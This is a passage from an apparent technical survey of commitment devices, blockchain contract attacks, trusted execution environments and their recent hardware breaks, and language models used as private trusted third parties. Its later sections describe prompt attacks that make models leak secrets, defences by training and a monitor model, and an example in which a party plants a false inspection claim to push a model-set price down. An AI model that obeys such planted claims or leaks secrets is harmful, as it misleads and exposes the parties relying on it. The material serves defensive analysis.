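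In their example, two countries dispute part of a newly ice-free seaway. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making a diplomatic announcement. If both send navies, they go to war and each gets −10. If only one does, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, they share control and get 2 each. Each could also claim the whole seaway, including the part in the other's territory, but a country that does this alone gets −10 because of international outrage.

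If both countries claim the whole seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement, the first gets 8 and the second gets −1. The total of 7 is higher than in any outcome of the smaller dispute. But each country may hope for a payoff close to 5, and no single agreement can give both that much.

Instead, they agree to write "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, turn the papers over together, and then do what a fixed table prescribes:

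| What they write | Payoffs without the agreement | What they do instead | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "announcement" | 2, 2 | Share the disputed part one time in five, otherwise toss a coin for the whole seaway | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First "navy", second "announcement" | 5, 0 | The first gets the whole seaway two times in three, the second one time in three | 5, 2 |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | Share the disputed part half the time, otherwise go to war over it | −4, −4 |

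Every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld give −5.5 for the last case, which also improves on −10 but doesn't fit this formula.) Because the two games have the same structure, we can reasonably assume that each country writes down what it would otherwise have done. Whatever that is, neither country is worse off, and at least one is better off. This is called a safe Pareto improvement, and it doesn't require anyone to predict how the dispute would have ended.

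If the countries use a public source of randomness, outsiders can check that they followed the table. The last row is the weak point, because when the lottery result is war, both countries would rather cancel it, and neither would complain to a court if they did. But if they expect to cancel the war, writing "navy" becomes less dangerous, so both have more reason to do it.

The countries could also promise never to take certain actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that deciding whether any such promise gives a safe improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. When the table can prescribe lotteries, as it does here, the countries can quickly find out whether an improvement exists.

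### Contracts about contracts

When players submit their commitments at the same time, neither can react to the other's. On a public ledger, contracts arrive one after another, and a contract can depend on those that come later. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) shows that if only one player can use a contract, that player becomes a Stackelberg leader, who commits first while the others respond. If both players have contracts, the first can also commit to a response to each contract the second might choose.

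Suppose Ben is first in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Ana's contract commits her to cooperate, his contract cooperates with probability 0.35. Otherwise, it always defects. If Ana accepts, she gets 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 on average. If she refuses, she gets at most 1. So she accepts, and Ben averages 0.35 × 3 + 0.65 × 5 = 4.3. Conditional commitments have prevented mutual defection, but almost the whole gain goes to Ben. Sun and colleagues cite experiments with a similar result, in which one learning agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the benefit of coordinating.

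An attacker can also use contracts to organise other people against a seller. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives an example with three bidders and two identical items. Suppose each item is worth 60 dollars to Ana, 80 to Ben and 100 to Carla, and all three know these values. In an ordinary first-price auction, Ben and Carla each bid just over 60 and win, so the seller gets about 120.

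Carla now publishes a contract under which she bids two cents if Ana and Ben both commit to bidding one cent, and otherwise bids just over 60 as before. If they comply, Carla wins one item, and Ana and Ben each have an even chance of winning the second. Ana's average gain rises from 0 to about 30, and Ben's from about 20 to about 40, so both comply. Carla's rises from 40 to almost 100, and the seller gets three cents.

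The attack works as long as the highest valuations aren't too far above the rest. If Ben's valuation were more than twice Ana's, he would prefer the ordinary auction. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that in large auctions with evenly spread valuations, the attack almost always works when there are up to 53% more bidders than items. The attacker can give free items to a few bidders who would otherwise refuse. Second-price auctions and the mechanism Ethereum uses to sell space for transactions are also vulnerable.

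Sellers can also use commitments against a buyer. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) compares the operators who take turns adding transactions to a ledger to popsicle vendors along a boardwalk. A popsicle is worth 100 cents to the customer but loses 10% of its value with each step to the next vendor. Competition normally keeps the first vendor's price at 10 cents, because the customer could walk one step and get a popsicle worth 90 cents for free. With a contract, the first vendor can threaten to undercut any other vendor who doesn't commit to an even higher price. The others then commit to higher prices, and the first vendor charges the full 100 cents.

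Landis and Schwartzbach think nobody could carry out this second attack yet, partly because most ledgers support only a limited set of instructions. They published it so that others could find defences before ledgers become more capable. To counter the attack on auctions, they suggest replacing or supplementing them with lotteries, which leave no price for bidders to push down. But lotteries are less efficient. If Ana, Ben and Carla drew lots for the two items, the winners' valuations would add up to 160 on average, compared with 180 when Ben and Carla win.

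An intermediary could also collect all the sealed contracts and open them together, as in Tennenholtz's program game, so that Ben would again risk asking for too much. But this works only if he can't bind himself before the submission. If he can first prove to Ana that his sealed contract makes the lopsided offer and that he can no longer change it, he is the leader again.

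## Protected hardware as the third party

With MPC, Ana and Ben have to turn their programs into circuits and evaluate every gate together. A trusted execution environment (TEE) instead runs ordinary programs, including ones with loops, at close to normal speed on a machine whose operator is not supposed to be able to read or change them. But Ana and Ben have to trust the company that made the chip and, as researchers have shown repeatedly since 2025, anyone who can physically access the machine.

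### How a TEE works

Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, many of which share one physical computer. A program called the hypervisor manages them, and on an ordinary computer it can read and change everything in their memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's server chips prevent this.

A small security processor on the chip creates a random key for each protected virtual machine and never gives it to the hypervisor. The chip uses this key to encrypt everything it sends to the memory modules. When the virtual machine pauses, the chip also encrypts the values the machine was working on.

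Encryption alone wouldn't stop the hypervisor from replacing some memory with an old copy. If Ana's program had recorded that Ben had used his only attempt, restoring an older copy would give him another. The chip therefore keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each block of memory and where the block belongs, and checks the table whenever the virtual machine uses that memory. The virtual machine then either reads what it last wrote or gets an error.

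Ana also needs evidence that this protection is on and that the machine is running the right program. Remote attestation provides it. Suppose she and Ben have agreed on a public program, the runner, which takes their two programs, runs them against each other and returns the results.

1. Ana and Ben each build the runner from its source code and compute its hash h, a short number that changes if even one byte of the code changes.
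2. The host, which owns the machine, starts the runner. The security processor computes h for itself as it loads the code.
3. Ana sends the runner a fresh random number c, called a challenge.
4. The runner creates a new pair of keys, one public and one secret. It hashes the challenge together with the public key K and passes the result, d = H(c, K), to the security processor.
5. The security processor signs a report that contains h, d and the version of its own software. It derives the signing key from secrets that AMD burned into the chip at the factory.
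6. Ana checks the signature against AMD's certificates, and h and d against her own values. She also checks that the chip's software is recent and that nobody has left a debugging mode on.
7. She encrypts her program and her type with K and sends them to the runner.

The challenge prevents the host from presenting an old report. Including the key in the report prevents the host from passing on a genuine report and then reading Ana's messages itself. Ben sends his own challenge, and he and Ana compare the keys they received. If the keys differ, the host may have started two runners and connected Ana to one and Ben to the other.

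Intel's current system, TDX, works on broadly similar lines. Its older system, SGX, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

### What attestation leaves open

Attestation identifies the runner's code but doesn't show that the code is any good. A runner with a back door will still have a matching hash, so Ana has to read the source code or rely on someone who has. The code also has to compile to the same bytes every time, or her hash won't match even if the host is honest.

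The hash covers only what the machine loads at launch. Ana's and Ben's programs arrive later, so the runner has to compare them itself before it lets his program see her type. If Ben's program took control of the runner through a bug, even a new report would look fine, because it would still describe the code loaded at launch.

Ana has to trust AMD's manufacturing, its handling of keys and the software on its security processor. She doesn't need to trust the host company's software or the staff who manage it remotely, but she does have to trust the host company not to attack the running chip physically. Asad and colleagues describe the overall effect as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one.

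The host can also switch the machine off at any time. If the host is working with Ben, it could deliver his result and cut the power before Ana gets hers. A TEE therefore does not guarantee fairness by itself, and Ana still needs the deadlines and deposits that protect her when a party stops early.

### An inventor and an investor

An inventor usually has to show an idea to an investor to get money for it, but an investor who has seen the idea no longer needs to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox, after Kenneth Arrow. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose clock was accurate enough to find longitude at sea. By the paper's account, he revealed it to claim a reward and then waited forty years for the money.

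In the model, an idea is worth ω if the investor backs it but only aω if the inventor develops it alone, where a is the fraction of the value that the inventor can keep without help. The investor can't judge an idea without seeing it, but can take whatever the inventor shows and pay nothing. The inventor therefore shows nothing and gets aω, and the investor gets nothing. If an idea is worth $10 million and a = 0.4, the inventor gets $4 million and the other $6 million is lost.

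Stephenson and colleagues propose that both sides send AI agents into a TEE, which could serve as the secure box that DiGiovanni and Clifton left unspecified:

1. The investor gives one agent a budget, and the inventor gives the other the idea.
2. Inside the TEE, the inventor's agent shows the idea to the investor's agent, and they bargain over a price.
3. If both accept, the TEE releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor.
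4. If either refuses, or time runs out, it deletes everything.

The agents split the gain from the deal evenly. This gain is (1 − a)ω, the difference between what the idea is worth with the investor and without. The inventor therefore gets

aω + (1 − a)ω/2 = ω(1 + a)/2,

or a share of (1 + a)/2, and the investor keeps (1 − a)/2. In the example, the price is 7 million dollars and the investor gains 3 million. Neither has a reason to stay out, and the inventor has no reason to hold anything back, because a larger disclosure means a higher price.

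The inventor could instead use zero-knowledge proofs to convince the investor that the idea has certain properties, but the investor has to know which properties to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and gets a proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline, when the product is actually an elephant. An agent that can inspect the product itself would notice that it isn't a forklift.

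Agents that make mistakes can still be useful. Suppose a = 0.2, so the inventor's share is 60%, and an idea is equally likely to be worth any amount up to 10 million dollars. The investor's agent misses the right price by a random amount in either direction, and the inventor's agent rejects any offer that is too low. With no budget limit, the investor breaks even on average when the errors range up to 4 million dollars. With a budget of 6 million, the right price for the best possible idea, the investor can tolerate errors of up to 6 million. These figures assume the mistakes are random. An inventor who could trick the investor's agent into overvaluing ideas would do it every time, and the budget would then limit only the loss on each deal.

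### How valuable a secret can be

Because TEEs can fail, Stephenson and colleagues suggest using secret sharing to divide the secret among n providers, any k of whom can reconstruct it. They then ask when k providers would gain by breaking into their own machines and sharing the proceeds.

Suppose that each breach is detected with probability p, independently of the others, and that every colluder pays a penalty C if any breach is detected. All k breaches go unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^k, in which case each provider gets ω/k. Colluding doesn't pay if the expected gain is no larger than the expected penalty:

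(1 − p)^k · ω/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)^k) · C.

Solving for ω gives the largest value that the arrangement can protect:

ω ≤ kC · (1 − (1 − p)^k)/(1 − p)^k.

With k = 3 and p = 0.5, the providers go undetected one time in eight. The condition becomes ω/24 ≤ 7C/8, so ω can be at most 21C. With a single provider and the same p, the limit is only C.

*NDAI* states this bound, but the bound doesn't follow from the inequality printed beside it. That inequality uses pᵏ as the probability of getting caught, as though the colluders were caught only if all k breaches were detected. It would give a limit of 3C/7 instead of 21C. The paper's appendix uses the right probability.

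The bound also assumes that colluders who get caught gain nothing from the secret. This may be true of stolen money, but nobody can take back an idea that a rival has already read. If the colluders keep their gain even when caught, the condition is ω/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)^k)C, and the limit in the example falls from 21C to about 2.6C. The limit then never exceeds kC, however good the detection is.

Stephenson and colleagues make a rough estimate for five cloud providers, any three of which can reconstruct the secret. They set p at 0.5% but assume that conspiracies are easier to notice than separate breaches, which gives three colluders a 4.4% chance of getting caught. The limit is then 0.138C. They set C at 7.5 billion dollars, a fifth of the estimated present value of all future profits from TEE services, so the providers can protect a secret worth up to about 1 billion dollars. If conspiracies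 are no easier to notice, the limit falls to about 340 million dollars.

The limit applies to the combined value of everything the colluders could steal at once. A thousand inventions worth 5 million dollars each would exceed it, although each one alone is far below it.

### Committing to forget

Schlegel and Sun's memory-erasing pill models cases like deleting the idea after a failed negotiation. A player who takes the pill can no longer distinguish some situations that it could before. The proof of erasure matters because forgetting in secret wouldn't change how anyone else behaves.

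Schlegel and Sun show that forgetting can replace a promise about prices. Suppose a customer may buy one item from a shop today and another tomorrow. The most the customer would pay for each is the same on both days, and to the shop it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 dollars. A shop that remembers charges 3 dollars today. If the customer buys, it charges 6 dollars tomorrow, and otherwise 3 again. The customer foresees this and buys today only if an item is worth at least 6 dollars to them. The shop then earns

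0.4 × (3 + 6) + 0.3 × 3 = 4.50 dollars

on average. If it forgets who bought what, it charges 5 dollars on both days, the customer buys half the time, and the shop averages 5 dollars.

The customer's average gain, however, falls from 3.25 to 2.50 dollars, and the two parties' combined average gain falls by 25 cents. Like the conditional contracts in the previous section, a commitment to forget can mainly benefit whoever makes it.

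Schlegel and Sun point out that a buyer of information can require the seller, here the inventor, to forget it too, because otherwise the seller could sell it again. This is easy if the seller is an agent that had the information only inside the TEE, but most inventors will have kept notes outside it.

On an ordinary computer, a promise to delete a secret is hard to believe, because the owner may have made a copy. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the secret arrives encrypted with a key that only the attested program has, so no readable copy exists outside unless the program sends one. But if someone breaks into the TEE during the negotiation and copies the secret, deleting the original afterwards doesn't remove that copy.

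### Programs that run only once

Ana may want Ben to get only one answer from her program. Schlegel and Sun connect this with one-time programs, which Shafi Goldwasser and others introduced in 2008. Software alone can't provide them, because Ben could copy the program before running it and then run the copy.

Ana could put her limit in a garbled circuit, which is an encrypted circuit, and give it to Ben. To evaluate it, Ben needs one key for each binary digit of his input. If Ana gave him the keys for both 0 and 1 at every digit, he could try as many inputs as he liked. So she puts each pair of keys in a simple hardware device that releases one key and destroys the other. Ben can then evaluate the circuit on only one input, and Ana doesn't have to be online when he does.

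A TEE can do the same with an ordinary program, but it has to record that the program has run and keep that record where the host can't reset it.

Ben can use copies of himself to evade a rule of one run per identity. One-time programs help if Ana issues only one, because fourteen copies of Ben then get a single answer between them. If she issues one to every newcomer, the copies can again combine their answers to find her limit.

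### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

The guarantees of a TEE depend on attackers not being able to read the protected memory or forge a report. Researchers have recently done both:

| Attack | Systems | Access needed | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX; Battering RAM also works on AMD | Physical | Secrecy of protected data |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's attestation through them | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Secrecy and attestation |
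| Extraction of AMD's root secret (2026) | AMD's older Milan chips | Software only | Attestation |
| TDXRay | Intel TDX | Software on the host | Secrecy of memory access patterns |

TEE.fail was the most damaging attack. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that hobbyists could carry it out with equipment costing under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put a comparable set-up at about $170,000. The attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). On fully updated Intel machines, the researchers obtained keys that let them sign false reports. Someone with such a key could run the agreed program without protection, read everything Ana sent, and still pass her checks. On AMD's newest chips, the researchers extracted secret signing keys from a protected virtual machine.

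Nvidia also sells graphics processors (GPUs) with TEE protection, which matters for AI systems because large models run on GPUs. The attestation of these GPUs depends on a protected virtual machine on the main processor. Using the stolen Intel keys, Chuang and colleagues could present a report from a GPU in a different computer as their own, and run AI workloads unprotected while passing Nvidia's attestation.

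The researchers also tested systems in use. BuilderNet assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum inside TEEs so that its operators can't exploit what they see. A dishonest operator could get around this and trade ahead of users undetected. Secret, a ledger for private smart contracts, gave all its validators the same master key, so breaking one machine exposed the data of every contract.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that such physical attacks are outside what its products protect against. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says that the company plans no mitigations. The vendors are being consistent, since they never promised protection against someone with physical access. But many users chose TEEs precisely so that they wouldn't have to trust the operator. A few months earlier, *Narrowing the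 Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) had argued that the vendors' threat models should include physical access.

Better chips probably won't arrive soon. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that an older consumer version of SGX resisted this kind of attack, but Intel has discontinued it, partly for performance reasons.

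The two software-only attacks matter even if attackers have no physical access to the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the secret from which AMD's Milan chips derive their signing keys. Asad and colleagues write that this was enough to forge reports for any software version on those chips. They add that AMD has patched the flaw the attack started from.

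TDXRay lets a host see which parts of memory a protected machine uses, but not what they contain. AMD classes the techniques as known and out of scope for its own products. The access pattern alone could hurt Ana, for instance if her program reads one part of memory when it accepts an offer and another when it refuses. She can avoid this by writing the program so that it accesses the same memory whatever her limit is. An MPC circuit has this property automatically.

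These results also weaken the bound on the value of a secret, which depends on providers fearing detection. KU Leuven (2025), the university behind Battering RAM, warns that someone like a maintenance worker could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. If the probability of detection, p, is zero, the bound is zero too. The penalty, C, may also be small, because an anonymous operator who owns one server has little to lose, whereas a cloud company could lose billions if it were caught.

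### Checking where the machine is

Ana can at least make sure that her data goes to a machine in a guarded building. She can't confirm the location from ordinary attestation, because a genuine chip signs the same kind of report in a data centre as in an attacker's garage.

Sakurai proposes that the data centre's operator sign a certificate for each chip's identification number. Ana then checks that the number in the attestation report is on one of these certificates. An attacker who has stolen a key from another machine can't pass this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that machine's number. In Sakurai's tests, the check added about five milliseconds.

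Intel and AMD have similar schemes for their own chips. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of which chips are where. Its members may have to inspect a machine in person, and a majority has to approve each entry.

All these schemes again rely on an institution as a trusted third party. Its role is smaller than an escrow agent's because it doesn't have to see Ana's data, but a dishonest employee with access to the machines could still carry out the attacks above. Neither Ben nor anyone he could bribe should host the runner.

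### Splitting trust across vendors

Ana and Ben could also split each secret among TEEs from different manufacturers. A stolen AMD key would then expose only the share on the AMD machine, and neither Intel nor AMD could read the whole secret on its own.

Using several TEEs protects the agents well against separate failures, but the TEEs may share a flaw, just as agents that are copies of one model may. TEE.fail and Battering RAM both work on Intel and AMD machines because the two companies encrypt memory in similar ways. Putting the machines in different buildings under different owners helps more against physical attacks than using different brands of chip, because one technician can reach all the chips in the same room.

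An AI system that runs on both an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU needs both to be secure, so combining them doesn't split trust. TEE.fail showed that breaking the attestation of one can be enough to deceive users about the other.

Splitting also works differently for secrecy and for correct results. To guard against a false result, Ana and Ben can run the whole computation on three machines and accept the answer that at least two give. But each machine then holds all their secrets. If each has an independent 5% risk of a breach, the chance that at least one leaks is about 14%. Giving each machine only a share of the secrets avoids this, but a program can't run on a share. If one TEE puts the shares together to run it, it holds the whole secret while the program runs.

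To avoid this, the TEEs have to run an MPC protocol among themselves, and Ana and Ben lose the speed that made a single TEE attractive. The protocol has to protect against malicious parties, which makes it slower than one for semi-honest parties. Attestation shows that every machine started with the right code, but an attacker who has broken into one can still make it send false messages.

Splitting also doesn't prevent a host from switching off its machine. If Ana and Ben need three of five shares, they can lose any two machines, but three hosts that stop responding can block the deal.

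## Running language models inside a protected computation

So far, Ana's and Ben's programs have been short enough for someone to read. Ana and Ben could instead submit language models with instructions to bargain for them, or have a single model act as the third party, reading both sides' secrets and announcing a result. Models can handle questions that nobody knows how to write as a circuit, such as whether two research groups are working on the same idea. But they need far more computation than a short program, and nobody can reliably work out what a model will do by reading its parameters.

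A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes billions of multiplications with the model's weights. Ana and Ben don't need a universal circuit to run the model, because its structure can be public even if its weights are secret. If they both use the same public model, their programs differ only in the instructions, which are short texts that a third party can easily compare.

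### The cost of cryptography

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, cite reported times of hundreds of seconds per token for cryptographic inference. One of their examples, the MPC system PUMA, takes about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), PUMA assumes three semi-honest parties and was the first system tested at this size. Most tests still use models no larger than BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018.

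Newer MPC systems are much faster. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) splits a user's text into shares for two servers, each with one workstation GPU. The model alternates between matrix multiplications, which the servers can do on shares, and functions that require comparisons, such as checking whether a number is below zero. For each comparison involving a secret x, a dealer prepares a random mask r in advance and gives each server a key. The servers reveal only x + r. Each server then uses x + r and its key to compute a share of the answer without sending any further messages.

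One pass through Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, takes 6.2 seconds for a text of 16 tokens and 10.6 seconds for 64. Each pass produces one new token, so this is about 30 to 50 times faster than PUMA. Sigma, an older system that Duddu and He cite, takes 6.5 to 12.5 seconds on the same hardware.

These times leave out the 4 to 7 seconds the dealer first spends generating 83 to 160 gigabytes of keys, which the servers can use for only one pass. The servers also need a fast connection. For the base version of BERT, Ma and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds in their own set-up, but projected 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 seconds over a slower long-distance one.

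Ana and Ben could each run one of the servers, but they would still need the dealer. Because the dealer knows r, it could work out x from x + r, so it must not collude with either of them. The protocol also protects only against semi-honest servers, and Ben might not follow its steps.

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server, and the user doesn't have to exchange messages with it during a forward pass. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Cachemir* that Llama-3-8B would take 97 seconds per token on an A100 GPU, based on timings of the separate parts of one layer. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on a 128-token text in 366 seconds on an H100, as described in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*. *Cerium* (2025) reports 43 seconds for processing a prompt with this model on several GPUs.

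An encrypted number allows only a limited number of multiplications before the server has to refresh it, and each refresh takes about 0.37 seconds on an H100. Kanpak and Unat (2026) point out in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* that most systems leave the last step of each pass to the user, who decrypts the model's scores, picks the next token, encrypts it and sends it back. In their own system, the server picks the token under encryption, and it has to process every candidate token so that it doesn't learn which one it picks. Generating one token this way with GPT-2 small, which has only about 124 million parameters, takes 544 seconds on an H100. The 1,072 refreshes take about 395 of those seconds. For Llama-3-8B, they predict 26 minutes per token for the refreshes alone.

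Ana and Ben would need a system of this kind because a model that bargains for Ana may write out its reasoning about Ben's secrets before it reaches a decision, and nobody should decrypt those tokens. They would also have to split the decryption key between them, whereas in these systems a single user holds it. So the estimate of "hundreds of seconds per token" is still about right, or even optimistic, for homomorphic encryption if nobody may see the intermediate text, but it is out of date for MPC with two semi-honest servers.

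Ben could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that he ran the agreed model correctly, but this would not hide Ana's input from him, because whoever makes the proof has to run the model on the actual inputs. Duddu and He count such proofs among the computationally demanding methods but do not report a separate timing for them.

### The cost of protected hardware

Inside a TEE, the model works with ordinary numbers. Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which running in a TEE slowed language models by less than 7%. The type of processor affects speed much more. *SpliTEE* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 4 billion parameters ran 14 times slower in an Intel TDX machine without a GPU than on an unprotected GPU. But they also ran 13 times slower on an unprotected CPU, so the protection itself caused little of the delay.

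A protected GPU avoids most of this, though moving data in and out of it takes extra time. *EnclaveX* (2026) finds that on an H200 GPU this overhead is high for short texts and few simultaneous users, and falls as text length or the number of users increases. Two agents exchanging short messages would therefore see more than the usual slowdown. Another option is to keep only the sensitive parts of the model in the TEE and run the rest on an ordinary GPU. *SecureInfer* (2025) does this at 8.44 tokens per second, about half the speed of the GPU alone.

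| | Method | Model and hardware | Work measured | Time | What the parties rely on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | MPC | Llama-3.1-8B, two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | One pass over 64 tokens | 10.6 s | Two semi-honest servers and a dealer who don't collude |
| Yu and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B, one A100 | One new token | 97 s | Semi-honest parties |
| Fan and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B, one H100 | One pass over 128 tokens | 366 s | A semi-honest server |
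| Kanpak and Unat | Homomorphic encryption, user offline | GPT-2 small, one H100 | One new token | 544 s | A semi-honest server |
| Duddu and He | TEE | Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Intel TDX and one H100 | One short answer | 1.9 to 3.2 s | Intel, Nvidia and the physical security of the machine |

Suppose Ana's and Ben's models write 1,000 tokens before they reach a deal. At 10.6 seconds per token, MPC would take about three hours, and longer in practice because the text soon exceeds 64 tokens. At 97 seconds per token, it would take 27 hours. In Duddu and He's system, the fastest model takes 1.9 seconds to produce a single answer padded to 48 tokens, so 1,000 tokens would take about 40 seconds.

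### A model as the third party

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a capable model can be the trusted third party. The parties agree on the model, the prompt, the allowed inputs and the allowed outputs. In Yao's millionaires' problem, the prompt is to say which of two numbers is larger, the inputs must be 32-bit integers, and the model can answer only "first" or "second".

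A circuit would do this job better, but the proposal is meant for tasks that nobody can specify precisely. For example, research groups could submit descriptions of their current projects and learn only whether they are competing. A regulator could ask whether a company stores customers' data insecurely, without seeing the company's code.

The model needs an environment that meets three conditions:

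- The model keeps nothing from one computation to the next.
- Information enters and leaves only by agreed routes, and the parties can check that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force.
- The model is good enough at the task and acts as all the parties expect.

Shumailov and colleagues write that current technology only partly meets these conditions. They point out that the protected GPUs available in early 2025 had no mechanism to keep their own memory confidential or guarantee that nothing remained in it, so operators had to physically isolate the GPUs and switch them off and on again.

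The parties also give up the proofs that cryptography offers, because those proofs require a precise function for the third party to compute. Nobody can write down such a function for deciding whether two projects compete, so Shumailov and colleagues call this approach's guarantees "more heuristic and thus weaker". Correctness depends on the model's ability, and privacy depends on the environment.

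However badly the model behaves, Ben still learns at most one bit per run if ordinary code outside the model releases only "yes" or "no", always after the same delay. That bit could still matter, because a model that Ben had manipulated might answer "yes" only if Ana would accept less than 9,500 dollars.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash could check graph colourings, a common example in cryptography. They gave it about a thousand random graphs with 5 to 25 points, coloured with three colours, and asked whether any connected points shared a colour. It was right only 35% of the time and recognised just 14% of the correct colourings. The prompt may partly explain the poor results, because it described the colours as 1 to 3 but gave an example that used 0 to 2. The model is also old by now, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Gemini often did better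 when it wrote code to check the colouring.

### A working version

Duddu and He built such an environment in a TEE that combines an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100. They tested it on three tasks:

- One party has a private document, and others ask questions about it.
- Several parties each have a private set of documents and want to know only which categories appear in every set.
- Parties ask questions about a private database, and the host must not learn which records contain the answers.

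Names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers in the documents counted as secrets.

Running an ordinary model in the TEE was not enough, because a party could trick it into repeating the secrets. With prompts designed for this, two of the three models leaked secrets in at least 99% of their answers on every task. Duddu and He added three defences:

1. They trained the models to resist leaking. During training, an algorithm altered a model's internal activations to make it reveal a secret, and the model learned to withhold the secret anyway. This changed only a small add-on, about 2% of the size of the model.
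2. A second language model, the monitor, reads every answer and looks for secrets, including paraphrased ones.
3. If the monitor finds one, the same language model rewrites the answer without it.

They also padded every answer to a fixed length, so that the host can't infer anything from how long an answer takes. The model reads every database record in the same order, whatever the question. An observer who sees which records it reads can pick out a relevant one only 5% of the time, compared with 63% if it reads only the records most similar to the question.

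The table gives the range across the three models. Accuracy measures overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The leaks include paraphrases.

| Task | Accuracy without defences | Accuracy with defences | Answers that leak under attack, without defences | The same, with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 0.64–0.81 | 0.62–0.80 | 59–100% | 1–3% |
| Shared categories | 0.68–0.78 | 0.64–0.69 | 49–100% | 2–4% |
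| Questions about a database | 0.64–0.69 | 0.62–0.67 | 80–100% | 0–3% |

Most of the models lost little accuracy, except Google's Gemma, which fell from 0.78 to 0.64 on shared categories. The models' scores on general-knowledge and common-sense questions fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

Training alone did not reliably prevent leaks. When attackers asked the models to describe or spell out secrets instead of repeating them, the share of Gemma's answers that leaked information from the database rose from 67% before training to 89% after. Adding the monitor and the rewriting reduced it to 5%.

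The true leakage is probably higher than these figures. Duddu and He call them a lower bound because they used an automatic tool to identify the secrets, and a secret that the tool missed never counted as a leak. The tool looked only for names, places, dates and contact details, so Ana would have to tell the system separately that the least she would accept is a secret. To count paraphrased leaks, Duddu and He used Qwen3-8B as a judge, but the monitor was also Qwen3-8B, so the judge may well have missed the same leaks as the monitor. On shared categories, the monitor failed to flag a quarter of the leaks from one of the models.

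Even if each attempt has a 3% chance of leaking a secret, Ben has a 46% chance of learning one after twenty independent attempts, so Ana has to limit his questions here too.

The defences also take much longer than answering the question. The models take 1.9 to 3.2 seconds to answer a question about a document, the monitor adds 8.6 seconds, and rewriting a flagged answer adds another 29.4. Reading the whole database takes about two to three seconds per record, so a single question about 1,000 records would take at least half an hour. Several parties can share that processing time if the model answers their questions in the same pass.

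### What the attestations prove

Duddu and He's TEE signs six kinds of statement, which certify that:

- it ran a model with a particular hash
- each party submitted an input with a particular hash
- this model produced this output from these inputs and the agreed prompt
- the monitor reached a particular verdict on the output
- the rewriting model produced the text that the parties received
- the model read every record in the database.

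Each later statement includes the earlier ones it depends on, so nobody can swap the model or an input without invalidating the rest. Signing the statements adds less than 0.2% to the running time, not counting about a minute at the start to hash the weights.

All of these statements can be true even if the result is unfair. Suppose Ana is selling a car to Ben. Each submits a private document about it, and the model sets the price. Ben's document includes the sentence "An independent inspection found serious engine damage, so any price above 8,000 dollars would be a mistake." There was no inspection, but the model treats the claim as true and sets the price at 7,900 dollars. The attestations correctly show that the agreed model read exactly what Ben submitted and chose this price.

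The secrecy that protects Ben's input also hides his trick from Ana, who would have read the sentence and objected if they had negotiated in the open. The hash of his input gives her some protection afterwards, because an arbitrator could make Ben hand over the document and check it against the hash, but Ana would first need a reason to suspect him.

Ben could also prepare his wording beforehand. Shumailov and colleagues warn that attackers can use an open model to search for misleading inputs on their own computers. Ben could try thousands of wordings against invented sellers and submit the one that gets him the lowest average price. Keeping the weights secret would make this harder, but it would also stop Ana from testing the model on her own machine. If she has never examined the model, she can use its hash only to check whether it is the same one as last time.

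The model might favour one side even if nobody manipulates it. It could set better prices for whoever writes more fluently, or its developer could have trained it to favour the developer's own customers. Ana and Ben can test for this by running the model on many invented cases, swapping the two sides and comparing the prices. This should reveal a general preference for buyers or for the party whose document comes first. It would probably not reveal a hidden trigger, such as a phrase that only Ben knows. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already checked the model for known backdoors.

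Duddu and He's tests don't settle this either, because they measure whether an attacker can extract secrets but not whether one party can steer the result in its own favour. Such steering would matter a great deal in one use Duddu and He suggest, auctions in which a model judges how credible the bids are.

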